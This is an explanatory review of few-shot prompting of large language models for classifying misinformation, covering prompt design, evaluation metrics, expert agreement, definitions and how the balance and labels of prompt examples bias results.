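# Few-Shot Prompting of Large Language Models to Classify Misinformation: Accuracy, Recall and the Need for Human Labels

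## What it means to classify misinformation with a prompt

Misinformation classification sorts posts, messages or news items by whether they contain false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the people who posted them. Researchers use it to measure how much false content circulates in a collection, and moderators use it to pick out posts for review. For years, building such a classifier took hundreds or thousands of examples labelled by hand. Since about 2020, people have also been able to use few-shot prompting, in which they give a large language model a description of the task in ordinary language, a handful of labelled examples and the text to classify. The model returns a label without further training. A model used this way is called a prompted classifier.

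Classifying misinformation with a prompt is attractive mostly because it might save labour. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) collected 950 Brazilian WhatsApp messages about vaccines. Four medical professionals each labelled every message, after three practice rounds in which they worked out what should count as misinformation. Writing a prompt with eight examples seems to take much less work, but its value depends on how much misinformation the classifier catches, how many harmless posts it flags, and how many labels people still have to make to measure both.

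### A language model as a classifier

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each error. "Large" refers to the number of weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Its training text contained 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Chat models are trained further to follow instructions better.

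Prediction turns into classification once someone arranges the text so that the natural next word is a label. An invented prompt for posts about food safety might look like this:

> Label social media posts about food safety.
>
> FALSE means that the post states or clearly implies something that the evidence contradicts. OK means anything else, including opinions, questions and jokes.
>
> Post: Freezing meat kills every germ in it, so you can skip the cooking.
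> Label: FALSE
>
> Post: My neighbour leaves soup out all night and it drives me mad.
> Label: OK
>
> Answer with one word, FALSE or OK.
>
> Post: Rinsing raw chicken under the tap makes it safe to eat.
> Label:

The opening line is the instruction. The definition after it says what counts as misinformation and excludes opinions and jokes, which another researcher might include. The two examples show how to apply the definition. The freezing post makes a false claim, while the soup post mentions a risky habit without claiming anything false about it. The prompt specifies a one-word answer because the software that collects the labels can record one word more easily than a paragraph. The post to be judged comes next, and the prompt ends at "Label:", where the most likely continuation is FALSE.

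Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning*, write the step as a formula, here in slightly simplified notation:

ŷ = argmax_y P(y | T, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K), x)

T is the task description, the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K) are the K example posts with their labels, and x is the new post. P is the probability that the model gives to a continuation y, and the classifier's answer ŷ is the most probable y. In the food prompt, K is 2. To label ten thousand posts, a program inserts one post at a time and sends the whole prompt again. The model's weights don't change, and nothing carries over from one post to the next.

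Real prompts often leave parts out. The one that dos Santos and colleagues used has a role ("health misinformation classifier"), two numbered labels, eight examples and an instruction to reply with 0 or 1. It doesn't define misinformation, so the model has to infer the meaning from the examples and whatever it already associates with the word. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection*, tried adding a definition and concluded that it helps. It mostly did. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 87.5% on one set of news titles, but the accuracy of GLM, a Chinese model, fell from 64.8% to 58.7% on another collection.

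The answer format matters, partly because a model may not follow it. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to rate statements by politicians and others as 0 (false) or 1 (true), and it sometimes returned 0.5 anyway. They then wrote a version of the prompt that allowed 0.5 for uncertain cases. With a different prompt, which asked for a score from 0 to 100, GPT-4 returned no usable number for 69 of 1,267 test statements. One of the researchers checked all 69 and found that nobody could have judged them without more context; some were bare headings such as "On banning earmarks". Researchers have to decide how to count such replies, and their choice changes the model's measured performance. Pelrine and colleagues labelled these statements at random to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

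A prompt can also instruct the model to write an analysis before its verdict, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Vysotska, Chupryna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the in-context learning capabilities of large language models for misinformation detection*, used prompts with and without this analysis on Ukrainian news from the messaging service Telegram, allowing four verdicts that ranged from "true" to "false". In one of their printed examples, GPT-3.5 did not follow the required format and ran its explanation together with the verdict.

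### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned classifiers

Deleting the two examples from the food prompt would make it a zero-shot prompt (K = 0), leaving the model with only the instruction and the definitions. Building a zero-shot classifier requires no labelled posts. Brown and colleagues call zero-shot both the most convenient setting and the most challenging, and note that even a person may struggle to guess the expected format of an answer without seeing one.

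Few-shot prompting adds labelled examples to the prompt. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take at once. Misinformation researchers tend to use fewer. The WhatsApp study used eight, and Chen and colleagues tested up to nine. The examples help some models much more than others.

In fine-tuning, a researcher takes a model already trained on general text and continues the training on labelled posts, which adjusts its weights to the task. The usual choice is an encoder model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which is small by current standards and, after fine-tuning, outputs a class instead of writing text. Brown and colleagues say fine-tuning typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, but researchers often use fewer. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 900 Reddit comments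 and held back a fifth for testing in each round, which left about 720 for developing each model. Researchers can fine-tune large models too. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMa2-7B, which has seven billion weights, and its accuracy on a collection of political and entertainment news rose from 67.7% to 84.4%.

A halfway option uses a language model only to convert each post into a list of numbers (an embedding). A simple statistical method then learns from labelled posts which numbers go with misinformation. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged but still requires a labelled training set.

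People sometimes loosely describe prompted classifiers as "zero-label". Wang and colleagues used the term strictly, for a method that uses no human labels in training. They gave a language model a few unlabelled texts and a description of the label they wanted, had it write new texts to match, and trained a second model on those texts. They contrasted this with few-shot prompting because few-shot prompts contain labelled pairs. The term "zero-shot" is also ambiguous. Brown and colleagues noted that others had applied it to methods that supply examples at the moment of use, on the grounds that the weights do not change.

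These classifiers also depend on labels in less visible ways. Pelrine and colleagues had to turn GPT-4's 0-to-100 scores into verdicts of true or false. Cutting the scale at 50 gave 64.9% accuracy on LIAR, a standard collection of nearly 13,000 statements with ratings from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Cutting it at 71 gave 68.2%, but they found that threshold by trying different values on a separate set of 1,284 labelled statements. Dos Santos and colleagues chose eight examples for the WhatsApp prompt after plotting one model's scores against the number of examples and seeing the curve flatten. Computing those scores required labelled messages, and measuring the accuracy of any of these classifiers also requires labels.

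### How to read the scores

Take 100 posts, of which 10 are false. A classifier flags 15 posts as misinformation, and 8 of those flags are right.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable posts | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

All the usual measures come from these counts. The last column gives the scores of a rule that flags nothing whatever.

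| Measure | Calculation | This classifier | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all posts | 91 ÷ 100 = 91% | 90% |
| Recall | false posts flagged ÷ all false posts | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 0% |
| Precision | false posts flagged ÷ all flagged posts | 8 ÷ 15 = 53% | undefined |
| Specificity | acceptable posts left alone ÷ all acceptable posts | 83 ÷ 90 = 92% | 100% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.64 | 0 |
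| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 scores of the two classes | 0.79 | 0.47 |

If 10 of 100 posts are false and a classifier flags 15 posts, including 8 of the false ones, its accuracy is 91%. A rule that labels every post acceptable has an accuracy of 90%, because accuracy counts every decision equally and 90 of the posts are acceptable. Recall, the share of false posts that are flagged, is 80% for the classifier and zero for the rule. But a rule that flags every post has perfect recall, so precision, the share of flagged posts that are false, matters too. The classifier's precision is 53%, because 7 of its 15 flags are on acceptable posts. Precision also drops as false posts become rarer, even if the classifier's recall and the rate at which it flags acceptable posts stay the same.

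F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier with one excellent figure and one poor one cannot get a good F1. In the Ukrainian tests, which used 200 true and 200 false items, DeepSeek-R1 with a plain prompt had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.43. Every item it flagged was false, but it missed more than half of the false ones. Its F1 was 0.60, where an ordinary average would have given 0.72. The English prompt that asked for analysis first raised its recall to 0.60 and lowered its precision only to 0.96, so these scores depend on the prompt as well as the model.

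F1 is normally calculated for the misinformation class alone. Macro-F1 averages that score with the F1 for the acceptable class (0.95 in the example), giving both equal weight however few posts one class has. Dos Santos and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main measure because only about 30% of their messages were misinformation.

An accuracy near 90% with a macro-F1 near 0.47 is a warning sign, because a classifier can get those scores by giving every item the same label. Chen and colleagues report a small neural network with 89.83% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 47.32% on a set of English news titles. Those are exactly the scores for giving every title the same label when 89.83% of the titles carry it, so the network had probably learned only which label was more common. Several prompted models had similar scores on that set. Chen and colleagues attribute the low macro-F1 of prompted models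 to the imbalance in the data and argue that smaller models overcome it through training, but at least this one evidently did not.

Macro-F1 can hide things as well. On the WhatsApp messages GPT-5.1, with eight examples, scored 0.786, and the best conventional classifier, a logistic regression on embeddings, scored 0.791. They are practically tied, yet they make very different mistakes:

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
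|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, eight examples | 80% | 94% | 61% | 74% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 83% | 71% | 71% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 would catch roughly 267 of the 286 misinformation messages and wrongly flag about 173 of the 664 other messages. The regression would catch about 202 and wrongly flag about 82. Dos Santos and colleagues recommend GPT-5.1 for screening, where missing misinformation is worse than wrongly flagging a message. For deleting flagged messages automatically, the regression would be a better choice than GPT-5.1, though it may be best to use neither.

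### From trained encoders to prompts

Early systems, as Vysotska and colleagues recount, ran classic machine-learning methods on features designed by hand, such as counts of particular words. Neural networks then learned their own features from raw text, and BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, made it normal to start from a general language model and fine-tune it. COVID-19 later became the field's main subject. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) records a surge of papers between 2020 and 2022, and lists a fine-tuned BERT with 100% accuracy on misinformation about tanning and 99.56% on essential oils. These scores are probably high in large part because the topics are narrow. To test how well such methods carried over to other material, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021) ran fifteen models on five datasets in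 *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, and found that models specialised in COVID-19 text had no significant advantage over general ones.

Few-shot prompting arrived with GPT-3 in 2020. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen. On many other tasks, GPT-3 with few-shot prompts was still far behind fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while the best fine-tuned model scored 89.3. For fact-checking, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, judged claims by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, instead of by a written answer. They also released two sets of COVID-19 claims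 to test the method.

*A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) used the same two sets in one of the first tests of ChatGPT, giving it 50 claims from each and no examples. ChatGPT judged 46 of the 50 scientific claims correctly. The paper reports 73% on the social claims, or 22 out of 30, because it leaves out the claims on which ChatGPT declined to give a verdict. Out of all 50, the figure is 44%. In May 2023, *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) described PolitiFact's own trial on 40 of its past checks, in which ChatGPT gave the same rating as the journalists half of the time. This is a harder test than true or false because PolitiFact's scale has six steps.

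In the same month, Pelrine and colleagues published their GPT-4 results. Given a zero-shot prompt for a yes-or-no verdict, GPT-4 classified 66.5% of the LIAR statements correctly. The best encoder they had fine-tuned on thousands of labelled statements reached 66.7%. GPT-4 nearly matched it without any training on the task, though random guessing gets about half right on this benchmark and all the models scored in the sixties.

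Fine-tuned encoders remain in use. Lee and colleagues sorted the 900 Reddit comments by whether the commenter believed a false claim, corrected it or did neither. On these comments, a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the best zero-shot model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On the WhatsApp messages, however, the best fine-tuned encoder scored 0.712, well below GPT-5.1 with its eight examples.

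## What the label "misinformation" refers to

Accuracy, recall and F1 all measure how well a classifier's output matches labels that people chose. Each label combines answers to several questions, and research teams combine them in different ways. A model's output can therefore differ from a label because the model got the facts wrong or because it applied a different definition of "misinformation".

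### Four judgements in one label

*Evaluating the Influence of Role-Playing Prompts on ChatGPT's Misinformation Detection Accuracy* (Haupt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on 36 tweets, including "Btw hydroxychloroquine cures Covid". A person labelling this tweet could ask whether the claim is false, whether it would mislead a reader, whether the writer endorses it, or whether it contradicts what health authorities were advising at the time. The answer to all four questions is yes, so the choice of question hardly affects the label.

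The definition matters a lot for other posts. Someone who quotes the claim to mock it repeats a falsehood without endorsing it. An accurate account of one patient who took the drug and got better could mislead many readers. Official advice can also change after a tweet is posted.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie et al., 2026) studied posts from Reddit's cancer forums. It defined cancer misinformation as false, misleading or scientifically unsupported claims that may lead to harm, and labelled the writer's attitude to the claim separately. Of the 161 posts that experts labelled as misinformation, 60 accept the claim, 70 accept it while asking a question about it, 17 only ask about it, 11 reject it, and three are unclear or mixed. A moderator who deleted every post labelled as misinformation would therefore delete the 11 that reject the claim.

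*Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media* (Fridman, Boyles and colleagues, 2025) defined misinformation as posts that promoted an unproven therapy as a way to treat or prevent cancer. Sarcasm and debunking did not count. A classifier that perfectly followed the rules for either these posts or the Reddit posts would make mistakes on the other set.

Haupt and colleagues counted a tweet as misinformation if it made a declarative claim that went against the official position of bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This gives annotators something definite to look up, but they need to fix a date. The tweets came from September 2021, and the researchers judged them by the positions of January 2022, because the training data of the ChatGPT version they used (GPT-3.5) ended around then. In principle, a tweet could therefore be labeled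 misinformation because of a position adopted after it was posted.

Opinions that merely ran against the guidance went into a separate category, "unaligned sentiment". The line between this category and misinformation is not very clear. "#Hydroxychloroquine is a safe drug" was classed as unaligned sentiment, although it is phrased as a factual claim. The misinformation category included a joke hydroxychloroquine label that listed side effects such as "sudden awareness of having been lied to".

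The results suggest that ChatGPT applied the label differently. The researchers gave it each tweet 30 times. With a plain prompt, it flagged the 12 misinformation tweets in 68% of runs on average, but hardly any tweet was near that average. It flagged nine of them in at least 20 of the 30 runs, and in 90% of runs overall. It flagged the other three once or never: the joke label, a remark that masks had become "a symbol of power", and a jibe that "breakthrough cases" used to be called "vaccine failures". All three work by insinuation. ChatGPT was good at spotting plain false claims but did not treat sneering as misinformation, which is a reasonable reading of the word.

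### Posts that divide people and models

Two experts in cancer care independently labelled the Reddit posts. Pessianzadeh and colleagues examined the posts where the experts disagreed about whether there was any misinformation and found three main patterns: questions that might be assertions, personal stories, and claims with unclear evidence or only a loose connection to cancer.

Some posts are questions, such as one that asks whether anyone has tried an Epsom salt soak for an inflamed prostate. It contains no false statement, and the writer doesn't claim that the soak works, but a reader may come away thinking that it might. The researchers' examples of misinformation include a similar post that asks whether a certain mushroom really kills cancer. The Brazilian WhatsApp messages about vaccines include "Who knows if it was some vaccine that went wrong?" The medical annotators labelled this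 message as misinformation, but 16 of the 20 models that dos Santos and colleagues tested labelled it as acceptable. It is hard to say whether the annotators or those models were right without seeing the rest of the conversation.

Personal stories are hard to label because they may be entirely true. One Reddit user reported that a "holistic MD" had prescribed ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, and that it had shrunk the user's enlarged prostate. The user may well have taken the drug and improved, but the post mostly leaves readers to infer that the drug caused the improvement, and that inference lacks support. Fridman and colleagues had the same difficulty with a pancreatic cancer patient who wrote that holistic care had "made all the difference". They labelled the post as acceptable because the patient had not said whether the care eased symptoms or slowed the cancer. Their rule of giving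 ambiguous posts the benefit of the doubt is workable, but a model can't infer it from the word "misinformation".

A true statement can also mislead through what it leaves out. One post that divided the cancer experts described a laboratory study in which "blessed seed" extracts inactivated breast cancer cells. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish but do nothing for patients, so the post could describe a real study and still raise false hope. Among the WhatsApp messages, the annotators labeled as misinformation a headline that China admits its Covid-19 vaccines are not highly effective. It reads like ordinary news, and 16 of the 20 models did not flag it. Dos Santos and colleagues class it with messages that spread distrust through framing or selected facts. To flag it, a model would have to judge why someone was sharing the headline in that group.

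Models can also make the opposite error, labelling angry posts as misinformation when they contain none. The message that the most models misclassified, 18 of 20, blames someone for refusing to buy vaccines, says in capitals that hundreds of thousands are dead as a result, and calls the person a genocidal murderer. The annotators found no misinformation in it. Dos Santos and colleagues suspect that the models associate inflammatory language with falsehood. The misinformation messages in their collection do contain almost three times as many capital letters on average as the others, but inflammatory language is a poor guide to whether any single message is misinformation.

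Some of these apparent errors may be correct classifications. Another message, which 17 models flagged as misinformation but the annotators did not, celebrates riots in Brussels and rails against "genocidal vaccines". The researchers think the models confused extremism with misinformation. But calling vaccines genocidal implies that they kill people on a large scale, so flagging the message for that reason is defensible.

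### How far experts agree

Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for more than two, and Krippendorff's alpha is a close relative. The basic formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. In the WhatsApp data, any two of the four annotators gave the same label about 82.5% of the time, calculated from the published counts. Because they called 36% of messages misinformation and 64% acceptable, they would have agreed about 53.9% of the time by chance. The kappa is therefore (0.825 − 0.539) ÷ (1 − 0.539), or 0.62, as dos Santos and colleagues report. It had been 0.65 in the last practice round, on 300 messages, so more practice had evidently stopped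 improving agreement.

Fridman and colleagues had two people label 1,064 posts and measured their agreement at an alpha of 0.68. They considered this acceptable but on the low side, and settled the disagreements case by case in meetings.

The experts who read the cancer posts on Reddit did much better on the basic question and much worse on some of the others:

| Judgement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
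|---|---|---|
| Is there misinformation? | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Is the writer seeking or sharing information? | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| What is the writer's stance on the claim? | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| What type of misinformation is it? | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| How risky is it? | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance agreement, but is less sensitive to one label being much more common than the rest. This explains why the two measures differ on the type of misinformation, where the experts put 72% of posts in a single category. Agreement on risk was poor even by AC1. Two cancer specialists reading the same false claim often disagreed on whether it posed a low, moderate or high risk to patients. This is a problem for anyone who wants a classifier to put the most dangerous posts at the top of a moderator's queue.

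The 0.85 is probably higher than researchers would get on ordinary posts. Pessianzadeh and colleagues used 200 posts that four language models had all labelled as misinformation and 200 that all four had labelled as acceptable, rather than a random sample. This gave the experts enough misinformation to work on but removed many borderline posts, as the researchers acknowledge. The WhatsApp sample was drawn at random from messages that mentioned vaccines, so its 0.62 is likely to be closer to the figure for ordinary posts.

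### What agreement implies for a classifier's score

If experts disagree this often, a classifier should be compared with a human annotator rather than with a perfect score. In the WhatsApp data, all four annotators agreed on 646 of the 950 messages, split three to one on 220, and split two to two on 84. Scored against the majority of the other three, an annotator would on average be right on about 85% of messages, with a macro-F1 of about 0.84.

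The logistic regression, with 83% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.79, is far from perfect but only a few points behind a medical professional.

A majority vote evens out individual annotators' mistakes, so a good model could predict the majority better than any one annotator does and score above 85%. But a score of 97% would be suspicious. The model would have to predict the outcome on messages that divided the experts, and it could only do that by picking up this panel's habits or by having seen the labels.

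Dos Santos and colleagues counted all 84 messages with tied votes as acceptable, which they describe as the conservative choice. Counting them as misinformation would have raised its share of the data from 30% to 39% without any annotator changing a vote. Some of the messages that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged may well be ties, which half the annotators also considered misinformation. Because the dataset includes all four votes on every message, researchers could report scores separately for unanimous and divided messages, which would be more informative than a more precise macro-F1.

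A different panel could also change the order of two classifiers whose scores differ by only a point or two on labels like these.

### Definitions in the prompt

People mean different things by the label, so it makes sense to define it in the prompt. In *Definitions Matter* (2023), Peskine, Korenčić and colleagues tested how much this helps. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 823 tweets mentioned each of nine Covid conspiracy theories. One version of the prompt gave only the theory's name, such as "Suppressed Cures". A second added a definition that the model had written after seeing 25 tweets that mentioned the theory and 25 that did not. A third used the definition from the human annotators' guidelines.

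| Prompt or model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Definition written by the model | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Definition written by people | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned encoder models | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The definitions barely affected recall. Given only a theory's name, the model already flagged most of the relevant tweets, along with many irrelevant ones. A good definition made it more selective, though still far less so than the fine-tuned models. Peskine and colleagues suggest adding sentences to the definition to rule out similar theories.

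The content of a definition mattered more than its length. The researchers found almost no correlation between the length of the model-written definitions and the results. One of those definitions described "Suppressed Cures" as the use of hydroxychloroquine as a possible treatment for Covid, while the human version described it as the belief that authorities were hiding effective medicines. A model using the first definition would flag anyone who discussed the drug, including doctors explaining why it didn't work.

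Peskine and colleagues also reread 45 tweets that, according to the human labels, the model had missed. By the annotators' own definitions, about three quarters of those labels were wrong, so the model's true recall was probably higher than 0.82. The share of errors among all the labels may be different, because they reread only tweets where the model and the labels disagreed.

A badly chosen definition of misinformation can make a model's classifications worse. Haupt and colleagues labelled their tweets by official positions, but their prompt used Google's definition, which describes misinformation as false information, "especially that which is deliberately intended to deceive". When they also told ChatGPT to answer as a liberal or as a conservative, its detection rate fell from 68% to 19%. It had flagged "Btw hydroxychloroquine cures Covid" in 28 of 30 runs with the plain prompt, but it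 never did so in either political role. In the published explanations, ChatGPT excused the tweet partly because its author was not deliberately deceiving anyone. A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, and the role-playing clearly caused most of the drop. Still, there is little reason to mention intent in a prompt when the labels ignore it.

Definitions can also fall short with newer models. When Pessianzadeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short definition of each type of misinformation but no examples, it scored a weighted F1 (an average that counts common classes more) of only 0.12. Part of the reason may be how the experts applied the categories. One post they labelled "fabricated content" was by someone who suspected that carrying an iPhone in a bra had caused a tumour. Most people would not call that fabrication, even though the person was probably wrong.

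### News items and users' own posts

Many benchmarks for this task consist of news headlines or statements by politicians, while moderators mostly deal with what ordinary users write. *Rethinking Misinformation Detection* (Belanger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, compared the two using 516 claims from news sources and 516 from users' own posts, mostly from the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social. Each set had equal numbers of true and false claims about health, politics and war, and no claim was longer than 300 characters. Six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, labelled each claim as true or false, with and without four examples in the prompt.

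The models generally did worse on users' posts than on news items. They wrongly flagged 32% of the true claims by users, compared with 27% of those in news items, and missed slightly more of the false ones. The gap was widest for health claims when the prompt had examples, with an estimated accuracy of 88% on news and 77% on users' posts. Without examples the figures were 76% and 70%, so the examples helped with both, but more with news. For political claims, the models did better on users' posts when given examples, reaching 85% compared with a little over 80% on news.

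Fine-tuned encoder models were more lopsided, wrongly flagging 28% of users' true claims but only 17% of true news claims. They also missed more false claims from news sources than from users. Belanger thinks the models had learned to treat the style of professional journalism as a sign of truth.

Belanger explains the overall gap with communication theorist James Carey's distinction between communication that transmits information and communication that holds a community together. News items mostly transmit information. People who post about their illness are often looking for company or trying to make sense of their experience, and a factual claim may be a small part of the post. The experiment did not test this explanation, and others are possible. For instance, 41 of the news claims came from fact-checking sites, whose verdicts the models may have seen in training.

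In Belanger's statistical analysis, differences in difficulty between claims accounted for far more of the variation than differences between the six models. Belanger tested only the easier claims, leaving out everything that fact-checkers had rated "mostly true" or mixed, because the test needed a clear right answer. Fridman and colleagues, by contrast, counted a post that mixed fact and falsehood as misinformation. The thesis's data also did not include posts like the Epsom salt question, which has no true or false answer, so the gap on unfiltered users' posts could well be larger.

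## What the examples in the prompt contribute

A prompt can explain a label with a definition or with posts that someone has already labelled. It is hard to predict how much the labelled posts will help. When Pessianzadeh and colleagues added labelled cancer posts to their prompts, the best model improved by about one point at detecting misinformation, while GPT-4o's score for naming the type of misinformation rose from 0.12 to about 0.7. Examples can show a model the answer format, the set of labels, how common each label is and where the annotators draw the line in borderline cases, and some also contain a useful fact. They help only where the model would otherwise have guessed wrong, and badly chosen examples can make it worse.

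### How a model uses examples without changing its weights

Examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights, but they can change its answer because the model computes each token from all the tokens before it. It draws on earlier text through its attention mechanism, whose components, called attention heads, select earlier positions and carry information forward from them. The food safety prompt ends with "Label:", which also appears twice earlier, followed once by FALSE and once by OK. Some heads, called induction heads, specialise in continuing repeated patterns like this, so FALSE and OK both become likely continuations. Which is more likely depends on how the new post compares with the two examples and on what the model learned in training.

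Xie and colleagues proposed a more abstract description in 2022, which Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, summarises. The model behaves as if it were working out which task the examples come from:

P(y | examples, x) = Σ_θ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | examples)

Each θ is a possible task. The probability of label y for a new post x is the average of its probabilities under each task, weighted by how likely each task is given the examples. The two food examples fit the task "flag false claims", but they fit "flag posts about meat" equally well. The written instruction rules out the second task, and so would a third example with a false claim about vegetables. On this account, a few examples mostly help the model choose among tasks it can already do. That would fit the results on the WhatsApp messages, where scores levelled off at about eight examples.

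### Answer format and label set

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) directly measures how examples affect the format of a model's answers. A model spread its probability over many possible next tokens when the prompt had no examples, but concentrated it on "yes" and "no" when examples were added. Randomised examples had much the same effect. The real examples still shifted the models' political scores, sometimes substantially, so their content had an effect too.

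Giving the examples random labels generally does little harm. When Min and colleagues did this in 2022, accuracy barely fell. Their explanation, as summarized in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), is that examples mainly show the model which labels exist, what the texts look like and what form the answer should take.

The labels still matter. Liu repeated the random-label result and then tried a different kind of bad example. The task was to decide whether a short description, such as "barks, fetches sticks", fitted a dog or a cat. Liu used six small base models, which lack the extra training that makes chat models follow instructions. With eight examples split evenly between the labels, the models classified 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", they classified 0% to 12% correctly. One of the models,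 Qwen3-8B, classified 42% correctly when seven of the eight examples were labelled "cat", and 0% when all eight were.

Liu also used nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex". The models put between 42% and 67% of their probability on the nonsense words from the examples, and less than 0.2% on the right answer. Liu argues that this contradicts the view that models infer a task, because varied nonsense should carry no information. That seems too strong, because someone who saw eight descriptions of animals, each answered with a nonsense word, might well conclude that the task was to answer with nonsense words.

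Liu measured which answer was ahead at each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. Around the middle layers, it was nearly always the correct one, but the last few layers replaced it with the label from the examples. A model can therefore have the information to classify a post correctly and still give the wrong label because of the prompt.

These results come from toy tasks and small models, and Liu found a much smaller gap, 18 points, in one instruction-trained model prompted in its normal chat format. Frontier models are probably less susceptible, but it still seems sensible to include at least one example of every label.

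Consistently reversed labels are harder for a model than random ones, because the model has to learn a rule that goes against its training. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reversed labels in both the examples and the expected answers, changing "hate" to "non-hate", for example, and found that all the models could learn such rules from examples. In contrast, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompted models struggled severely with reversed yes/no answers, while fine-tuned ones did significantly better. Both results are possible if the models learn the rule slowly. Few teams would reverse their labels, but many use "misinformation" in an unusual way, such as applying it to questions about unproven treatments. A few examples will probably move a model only partway towards such a usage.

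### Balance and order

The mix and order of labels in the examples also affect the answers. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two well-known biases, towards the label that appears most often in the examples and towards the one that appears last. Models also favour label words that were common in their training text. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that models may link a label to the length of the texts. If all the misinformation examples are long forwarded messages and all the acceptable ones are one-liners, a model could start flagging long posts as misinformation.

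Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured the effect of balance on a similar yes/no task. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether another model's answer to a question about a video was acceptable, given the correct answer. The researchers kept the same 200 answers for each of two datasets and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt. They compared the judge's verdicts with those of two human annotators, using Claude Opus 4.7 to settle disagreements.

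| "Yes" and "no" examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Annotators' verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "yes" examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers on NExT-QA and wrongly rejected only 7. With three "no" examples, its errors were about evenly split between the two kinds. Ahmad and colleagues think that the model already tends to answer "yes", so "no" examples first have to cancel this tendency. That is plausible, but each kind of imbalance was tested with only one set of examples, and the set with three "yes" examples also had a different mix of question types. Those particular examples may therefore explain part of the size of the effect. Prompts with a single example showed an effect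 in the same direction, with acceptance 5 to 7 points higher after a "yes" example than after a "no" example.

A classifier that already flags too many posts, as GPT-5.1 did on the WhatsApp messages, could get worse if most of the examples in its prompt are misinformation. The usual precaution is to include equal numbers of examples from each class. This overstates how common misinformation is, but eight examples can't represent a rate of one post in fifty anyway.

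Researchers can also correct for the prompt's bias afterwards, which they call calibration. In a common version, they run the same prompt with a post that has no content, such as "N/A", and divide the probabilities for each real post by the result:

score(y) = P(y | prompt, post) ÷ P(y | prompt, "N/A")

Suppose the input "N/A" scores 0.7 for FALSE and 0.3 for OK, and a real post scores 0.6 for FALSE and 0.4 for OK. Without calibration, the answer is FALSE. Calibration divides the post's scores by those for "N/A", which gives 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 for FALSE and 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33 for OK, so the answer becomes OK.

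The method assumes that an empty post should make all labels equally likely. This is doubtful for misinformation, since an empty post contains no false claim and a good classifier should call it acceptable. Dividing by the label probabilities for an empty post would then push real posts towards FALSE. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* mentions work in which the average over a batch of real inputs was a better baseline, but that would also flag too many posts if misinformation is rare in the batch. Calibration also requires the label probabilities, and it left 40 points of the gap in Liu's models.

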